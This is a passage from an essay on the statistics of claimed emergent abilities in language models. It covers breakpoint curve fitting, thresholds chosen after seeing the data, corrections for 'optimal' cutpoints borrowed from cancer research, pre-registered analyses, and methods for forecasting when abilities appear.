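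To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the few largest models available for fitting and keeping the number of breaks that best predicts their results. This method can't reveal a sharp break beyond the data. In their experiment on four-digit addition, the break came at a training set of about 415 examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only when they had results for training sets up to at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average over more than 1,000 runs. In a simulation without noise, they still needed results up to 415 examples, because smaller training sets contained almost no information about the rest of the curve.

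They found more variation between runs when the horizontal axis was model size than when it was training data, which makes size harder to work with. Fitting seven GPT-3 sizes was enough to predict the 175B model accurately on some tasks, but they write that many others would need considerably more than seven points. Later users have had more data. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see, fitted a one-break version of the curve to 47 checkpoints of models from 22M to 2B parameters and tested it on 33 checkpoints at 4B and 8B.

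### A verdict from three sizes

Huang, Liu and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion from far fewer model sizes in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (May 2026). They had a language model rate emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10 on several qualities. Before scoring, they predicted that one quality, emotional calibration, would improve gradually with model size, following a power law. They then declared the prediction "definitively falsified" in all four model families they examined.

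Huang and colleagues judge emergence using Cliff's δ, which compares neighbouring model sizes in a family. It is the chance that a random conversation with the larger model scores higher than one with the smaller model, minus the chance that it scores lower. They treat values above about 0.5 as emergence. The table shows the largest value they report for each family, next to the value they give in another appendix when describing where emergence appears.

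| Family | Largest δ | δ in the other appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.911 | 0.715 (4B to 9B) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.911 | 0.823 (Flash to Pro, for a group of qualities) |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.610 | 0.049 (Haiku to Sonnet) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.530 | 0.371 (nano to mini) |

The two columns describe different pairs of models, which may explain some of the differences, but two values in the last column are below the threshold that all four families supposedly pass.

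Even if the larger values are right, δ measures the size of a difference, not the shape of a curve. If scores are normally distributed and the average rises by exactly one standard deviation at every size, δ is 0.52 at every step. A straight line would therefore count as emergent everywhere, just as splitting a steady trend at any point gives a significant difference. The developers of the three commercial families haven't published parameter counts, so outsiders can't check whether those models follow a power law in model size.

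Taking the largest δ in each family also favours high values. Huang and colleagues account for this problem elsewhere in the paper, where they pick the largest of 198 changes between model generations and simulate how large the maximum would be from noise alone. They don't describe doing this for the gradual-scaling test.

The only fits to model size use three Qwen3.5 models, with 4B, 9B and 27B parameters. Straight lines on logarithmic axes gave an R² between 0.76 and 0.86 for most qualities, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that jumps dominate. But an R² in this range could come from either a late jump or steadily diminishing returns. It would be 0.82 if nothing changed up to 9B and the whole rise came after it, and 0.79 if 85% of the rise came before 9B. With three points, an R² of 0.8 doesn't establish that there is a slope (p ≈ 0.3).

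The three models also leaked their private reasoning into the reply, a formatting fault that affected 72% of conversations at 4B, 43% at 9B and 28% at 27B. Removing the affected conversations reversed one of the paper's comparisons between dense and mixture-of-experts models. The paper reports no such correction for the gradual-scaling test, so part of the apparent gain in emotional calibration may come from larger models leaking their reasoning less often.

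Huang and colleagues deserve credit for recording their predictions in advance and reporting that six out of ten failed. Their data suggest that some larger models handle these conversations much better than smaller models in the same family, but don't show whether the improvement was gradual. They say that a broken neural scaling law would be the right curve to fit, and that it has five to seven free constants and needs at least five model sizes. They plan to add models of about 1B and 14B parameters, which would bring the number of Qwen sizes to five. But a curve with five constants can generally pass through five points exactly, so there would still be no data left to test it.

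## Thresholds and other choices made after seeing the data

An analyst who has already seen the results can pick the cut-off that separates the models most cleanly, the metric or task with the steepest rise, or the axis on which the models line up best. The analyst can also find a reason to leave out a model that doesn't fit. People can do all of this without being dishonest, and even someone who runs only one test may have chosen it because of how the plot looked.

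### How often a search finds a threshold

Suppose there is no threshold, and an analyst runs seven independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The seven possible cuts through eight models ordered by size aren't independent, because moving the cut by one place moves only one model to the other side. For eight models that are all guessing, the rate is roughly a fifth, as in the last section, or about four times the nominal 5%.

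People who read a threshold off a plot look for a size that separates the good models from the bad ones, and they may not run a test. Suppose eight models have different accuracies that are unrelated to their sizes. The table gives the chance that every model above some cutoff size outscores every model below it.

| Where the analyst may put the cut | Chance of a clean separation |
|---|---|
| Between the fourth and fifth models, fixed in advance | 1.4% |
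| Anywhere with at least two models on each side | 9.6% |
| Anywhere | 28% |

If the cut can be placed anywhere, more than a quarter of these meaningless ladders have a clean threshold. In most of those, the cut separates a single model from the rest, because the smallest model has a one-in-eight chance of scoring lowest and the largest has the same chance of scoring highest.

Three cut-offs, two metrics, two axes and the choice of whether to drop one awkward model give 24 possible analyses. If these were independent and each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. The real figure is lower because the analyses overlap, but calculating it requires knowing which of them the analyst would have been willing to report.

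### "Optimal" cutpoints in medicine

Cancer researchers have long had the same problem when they measure a substance in a tumour and want to know whether patients with high levels do worse. *Evaluating the effect of optimized cutoff values* (Lausen and Schumacher, 1996) describes a common strategy, which is to divide patients into high-risk and low-risk groups at an "optimal" cut-off. The researcher tries each observed level as the cut-off, compares the survival of the two groups, and keeps the level with the smallest p-value.

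Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to cut-offs derived from the data but considered it reasonable to divide patients into three equal groups, because a researcher can decide on that without looking at the outcomes. The standard warning is Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, summarized its findings for a cancer journal that was still publishing such analyses. Searching for the best cut-off raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 40%, and a p-value of 0.002 at that cut-off is equivalent to only about 0.05 after accounting for the search. The rate is higher than for eight models because a study with many patients has many more possible cut-offs.

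The 1994 paper also proposed a correction. If the search leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of values, and the smallest p-value is between 0.0001 and 0.1, then

P_corrected = −1.63 · P_min · (1 + 2.35 · ln P_min).

Altman applied the correction to a breast cancer study that had reported p-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers. The corrected p-values were 0.29 and 0.06, so neither marker remained significant.

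More recently, *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* searched for the best cut-off on a gene's activity in three groups of brain tumour patients. In one group the best cut-off gave p = 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction. The best cut-off was at the 25th percentile of activity in one group, near the median in another and at the 67th percentile in the third. High activity also appeared protective in one group and harmful in the other two.

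A corrected p-value is more trustworthy evidence that the marker matters, but the correction doesn't make the cut-off more reliable. Altman mentions a review of 11 studies of another breast cancer marker, whose cut-offs ranged from 24 to 78 units. Floors for the same ability could easily vary as much between emergence studies, for the same reason.

The formula assumes a large sample, so it doesn't suit a ladder of eight models. A tester can instead shuffle the accuracies among the sizes, find the best cut in each shuffle, and count how often it is at least as good as the best cut in the real data. Eight models have only 40,320 possible orders, so a computer can check them all. Statisticians call this kind of test maximally selected because it uses the best cut from each search.

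Shuffling tests only whether accuracy is related to size, so a steady rise would pass easily. Altman similarly notes that, for tumour markers, the method gives no information about the shape of the relationship. Someone who claims a break has to simulate data from a smooth rising curve, as in the last section.

### The sharpest curves in a large suite

Choosing which tasks to report can exaggerate jumps even if nobody searches for a cut-off. Suppose a suite has 200 tasks with 100 questions each, and the true accuracy of eight models rises on every task by exactly 5 points per doubling, from 30% to 65%. The measured gain between two neighbouring models has a standard error of about 7 points. The largest of the suite's 1,400 such gains will typically be about 28 points. A paper that showed only the task with that gain would seem to have found a jump. If the researchers gave the same two models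 100 new questions of the same kind, the expected gain would be 5 points.

This effect shrinks with longer tests, and it can't explain the largest rises on record, such as GPT-3's climb from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition. But it is a reason to doubt the apparent sharpness of the best examples from any large collection, including the more than 200 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues searched.

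Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015) measured the combined effect of both kinds of selection in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, a review of 15 studies that used the texture of tumour scans to predict patient outcomes. The studies averaged 44 patients and 38 hypotheses, and many also searched for the best cut-off. Chalkidou and colleagues estimated, from the number of hypotheses alone, that the average chance of at least one false positive was 76%. None of the results they could correct remained significant.

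They also took survival data for 21 patients from one of the studies and replaced the scan measurements with 100 sets of random numbers. Ten of the 100 sets predicted survival "significantly", twice the five expected at a 5% error rate.

For the number of hypotheses, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which

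p_k ≤ (k/m) × 0.05.

All results up to that rank count as significant. With 200 tasks, a single sharp curve would need a p-value of 0.00025 or less. If 20 tasks gave strong evidence, the twentieth-smallest p-value would need to be only 0.005 or less. An emergence study would first need to correct each p-value for the search for a breakpoint. If the sharpest of the 200 tasks had a p-value of 0.002 at its best cut, the corrected value would be about 0.05, far above the 0.00025 that a single sharp curve needs.

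### A threshold near 3B active parameters

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) tested 15 open language models from five families as controllers of a load balancer, a program that spreads web requests over several servers. About a third of the servers were faulty and returned an error on 5% of requests. Every ten seconds, the model received each server's error rate and could reduce a server's traffic or take it out of service. The experiment consisted of 224 ten-minute runs.

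Chauhan and Pendyala report a capability threshold near 3B active parameters. Models above it typically removed about 88% of the errors that users would have seen, while models below it were unreliable and sometimes made things worse. They call the threshold approximate and name two exceptions. Google's Gemma 4 E2B succeeds with 2B active parameters, and IBM's dense Granite 4.0 Micro fails with 3B.

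The paper mentions no cut-off chosen in advance, but it includes enough results to try several. One of its measures is F1, which combines the share of faulty servers that a model removed with the share of removed servers that were faulty, and has a maximum of 1. Another is the share of runs in which the model removed every faulty server and no healthy one. For each rule in the table, the best split is the one that puts the fewest models on the wrong side.

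| A model succeeds if | Best split by active parameters | On the wrong side | Best split by total parameters | On the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 is at least 0.75 | 1.7B–2B | 0 | 1.7B–2B | 0 |
| F1 is at least 0.85 | 1.7B–3B | 2 | 3B–4B | 0 |
| At least 75% of runs are exactly right | 3B–3.6B | 2 | 3B–4B | 1 |
| At least 90% of runs are exactly right | 3.6B–4B | 2 | 3B–4B | 2 |

The second row matches the groups that Chauhan and Pendyala describe. Total parameters separate those groups without exception, because Gemma 4 E2B has 5B in total and Granite 4.0 Micro has 3B. With the lower cut-off in the first row, active parameters also separate the groups without exception, but the threshold falls to about 2B. The best split by active parameters therefore ranges from below 2B to nearly 4B, depending on the rule.

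The two exceptions also switch groups within the paper. The table of F1 scores lists models by total size, with Gemma 4 E2B above the line and Granite 4.0 Micro below it. But Chauhan and Pendyala compare response times by splitting the models at exactly 3B active parameters, which, as they note, reverses both placements.

F1 is clearly related to size in these data. If it were unrelated, the chance that the seven lowest scorers would also be the seven smallest models in total parameters would be 1 in 6,435. A search over every cut with at least five models on each side would find a clean separation less than 0.2% of the time. These odds treat the models as independent, which members of the same family aren't, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. The weak parts of the claim are the 3B threshold and the use of active parameters to measure size.

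The scores also depend on speed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, set to reason at length, typically took 18 seconds per decision and completed about half of its 60 turns. It removed 74% of the errors, compared with 88% at lower reasoning settings, so faster hardware might have changed its score. All the runs used the same seed and prompt, so the results don't show how much changing either would move the threshold.

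Evaluating a few new models could test the rival thresholds. For example, a mixture-of-experts model with 8B total and 1B active parameters should fail if 3B active parameters are necessary, and succeed if about 4B total parameters are enough.

### A minimum score in the code

Some analytical choices never appear in the paper. Two researchers who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the code for an early version of Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts. In that version, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The paper said that a model's average on a difficulty tier could be negative, but the code raised every negative average to zero.

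The minimum mattered most for small models, which tend to guess instead of refusing. It raised the overall scores of models below 1B from about −39% to about 5%, but those of the largest open models only from 51% to 57%. It therefore flattened the line that Li used to convert scores into sizes, so that a 10-point gain in score implied a model 4.8 times as large instead of 2.3 times. It also raised R² from 0.82 to 0.92.

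Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name. After they removed those questions and the minimum, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. The new estimate is well below the original 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion, which allowed for scatter among the models but not for a different scoring rule. Benjamin and Lawrence don't trust their own figure either, and treat the gap as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models.

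A minimum score can also create the flat part of an emergence curve. Suppose six models of increasing size score −60, −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40% on a difficult tier. The scores lie on a straight line. With a minimum of zero, they become 0, 0, 0, 0, 20 and 40%, and the ability seems to emerge at the fifth model.

Li's findings on model size, release date and total parameters held up in all the checks Benjamin and Lawrence made. They add that the difference in R² exaggerates the advantage of total parameters, because the active sizes cover a narrow range. The typical error in estimated size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

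Nothing shows that Li added the minimum to get a particular result. But readers of the paper couldn't have known about the minimum, and the error was found only because Li had published the code. The minimum no longer matters, because Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers.

### Outlier features in newer models

In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported a transition inside models at about 6.7B parameters, where the same outlier features began to appear across many layers. Outlier features are positions in a model's internal working memory that hold unusually large values. They warned against generalising from models below that size to models above it. Their definition has three cut-offs: a feature counts only if its value is at least 6, in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions.

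An informal re-run with the same three cut-offs found no such jump in newer models. In five dense Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the average outlier feature affected between 30% and 35% of layers, with no trend. In seven mixture-of-experts models, this share ranged from 29% to 63% and did not track either total or active parameter count.

The flat result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definition excludes features that affect fewer than 25% of layers, so the average share of layers affected can't fall below 25% at any model size. In the same re-run, the count of outlier features drops sharply, from 16,563 in the 1.7B model to 1,042 in the 4B model, and then stays between about 780 and 990 in the larger ones. Whether an analyst reports a transition between 1.7B and 4B could therefore depend on whether they plot the count or the share of layers.

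The re-run also covers only one family of dense models, and newer models differ from those of 2022 in architecture and training data. The re-run gives some reason to doubt that 6.7B is a general threshold, but it doesn't refute the original finding about the older models.

### The case for exploratory thresholds

Researchers can't fix a cut-off in advance for an ability that nobody expected. Wei and colleagues found many of their examples by looking through existing results, and a rule against this would have prevented a useful survey. A threshold found after the fact can also guide the next experiment, as the one at 3B active parameters could for load balancing. Defenders of exploratory work usually argue that it does no harm if researchers label it as exploratory and someone then tests the finding on new models.

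I find no fault with that defence in principle, but labels tend to disappear when other people repeat a result.

 A number such as 3B is easy to quote, and the two exceptions are easy to leave out.

*PrognoScan*, a database for screening genes that might predict survival, tries every cut-off between the 10th and 90th percentiles and corrects the smallest p-value for the number of cut-offs tried. An emergence benchmark that automatically reports the steepest step on each task could likewise correct for the number of steps compared.

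### Choices fixed in advance

A tester can avoid most of these problems by writing down the analysis before measuring anything. For an emergence curve, the plan should include the models, the size axis, the prompts, the metric, the cut-off, the rule for excluding a model, and what result would count against a threshold. With a single planned test, the false-positive rate stays at 5%.

Planning an analysis in advance works only if the results are still unknown. Many open models already have published scores on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, so a plan to test them on those benchmarks would mean little. The test needs new models or new questions. New questions remove chance effects from the original question sample, but the same trained models would still have any chance effects from their random seeds, which only new training runs or new models can address.

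Researchers who fix a threshold in advance can still explore others afterwards. In *Associations Between Serum Bone Biomarkers in Early Breast Cancer*, researchers chose a cut-off of 70 for one marker in advance and used it for their main analysis. They then tried other values and found that the best was about 64, which was close enough that they kept 70. The paper reports both values and makes clear which came first.

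If nobody planned the analysis before seeing the data, the next best option is to report the result under every reasonable choice, as in the table of rules for the load-balancing study. If the threshold stays in one place, the choice of rule didn't create it. If it moves from below 2B to nearly 4B, reporting the range is more honest than reporting any one number. Reporting every choice doesn't correct for selection among tasks, because a task picked for its steep curve may look steep under every rule.

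Plans made in advance can also produce disappointing results, which is part of their value. For example, the predictions of Huang, Liu and colleagues failed, and *Lagged Coupling* reached an indeterminate result. In both cases, an analyst free to change the rule afterwards might have found something to report.

### Forecasts from fine-tuned models

A forecast made before anyone trains the larger model leaves little room for choices made after seeing the data, but it is difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that loss often predicts accuracy poorly even for existing models, and models that don't yet exist should be harder to forecast.

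The hardest case is a task on which every available model is still guessing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) approaches it by giving small models extra training on the task. With enough examples, models that had been at chance begin to improve, and with more examples even weaker models do. The method has four steps:

1. Take many checkpoints of a small model and fine-tune each on different numbers of examples.
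2. For each number of examples D, find the pre-training loss E at which accuracy leaves chance, using a hinge.
3. Describe how that point moves with the formula E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants to be fitted.
4. Set D to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

A single fit covers the second and third steps. The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3B model and counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the loss at which accuracy actually rose above chance. With all the 3B checkpoints, the forecasts were successful on all four tasks. The researchers then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the method could make a successful forecast.

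| Task | What it tests | Compute needed for the first success, relative to the forecaster's best model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These distances are short, and the paper contrasts them with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for abilities that had already begun to improve. The GSM8K figure is also generous, because one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the researchers counted from the earliest success.

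An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size, and in the invented example from the section on scoring rules, it roughly doubled the floor. The researchers also knew the right answers when they compared versions of their formula, and they preferred the version that generally did best on these four tasks. The results show that the method can recover known transitions, which is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of an unknown one.

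They did make one forecast without knowing the answer. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers predicted that the ability to solve them would most likely emerge at about 325B parameters, with a range from 250B to 500B. Testing this would require a larger model trained on the same data, so the forecast remains unconfirmed.

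### A forecast with frozen constants

*The Kinetics of Training* (July 2026) fixed its constants before measuring the models it made predictions about. Its horizontal axis is training time, so it forecasts when a model will acquire induction (continuing a repeated sequence, as in the Pythia list task), not how large the model must be. The early sign it uses is the formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token.

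In five Pythia models, induction appeared at about 1.241 times the training step at which the early sign appeared. The study fixed this ratio, then used it to forecast when induction would appear in six other Pythia models. All six forecasts fell within the planned margin of 25%, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, from a different model family, had a ratio of 1.244.

The study counts an ability as having arrived when its score first passes 0.5. It repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 and with two ways of estimating the step between checkpoints, and the median error ranged from 4.4% to 13%. With 200 random heads as the early sign, the error was 42.5%. The study labels a later comparison with a second ability as post hoc and doesn't count it among the forecasts.

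The 25% margin was too wide to test the ratio well. A prediction that induction would arrive at the same time as the early sign would typically have been 19% too early, and would still have passed. The median error of 5% is better evidence for the ratio. Five of the six new models are versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, so they closely resemble the models used to fit the ratio. The 1B Pythia model, which was outside the original range of sizes, and OLMo-1B are harder tests.

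The early sign also gives little warning, since induction follows after only about 25% more training time. A second version of the forecast uses a single attention score from step 512, when every model is still at its starting level on induction, and has a median error of 12.8%. To forecast a floor in parameter count this way, researchers would need an early sign that appears in smaller models, and the ratio between the model size at that sign and the size at the floor would have to hold in model families they haven't yet measured.
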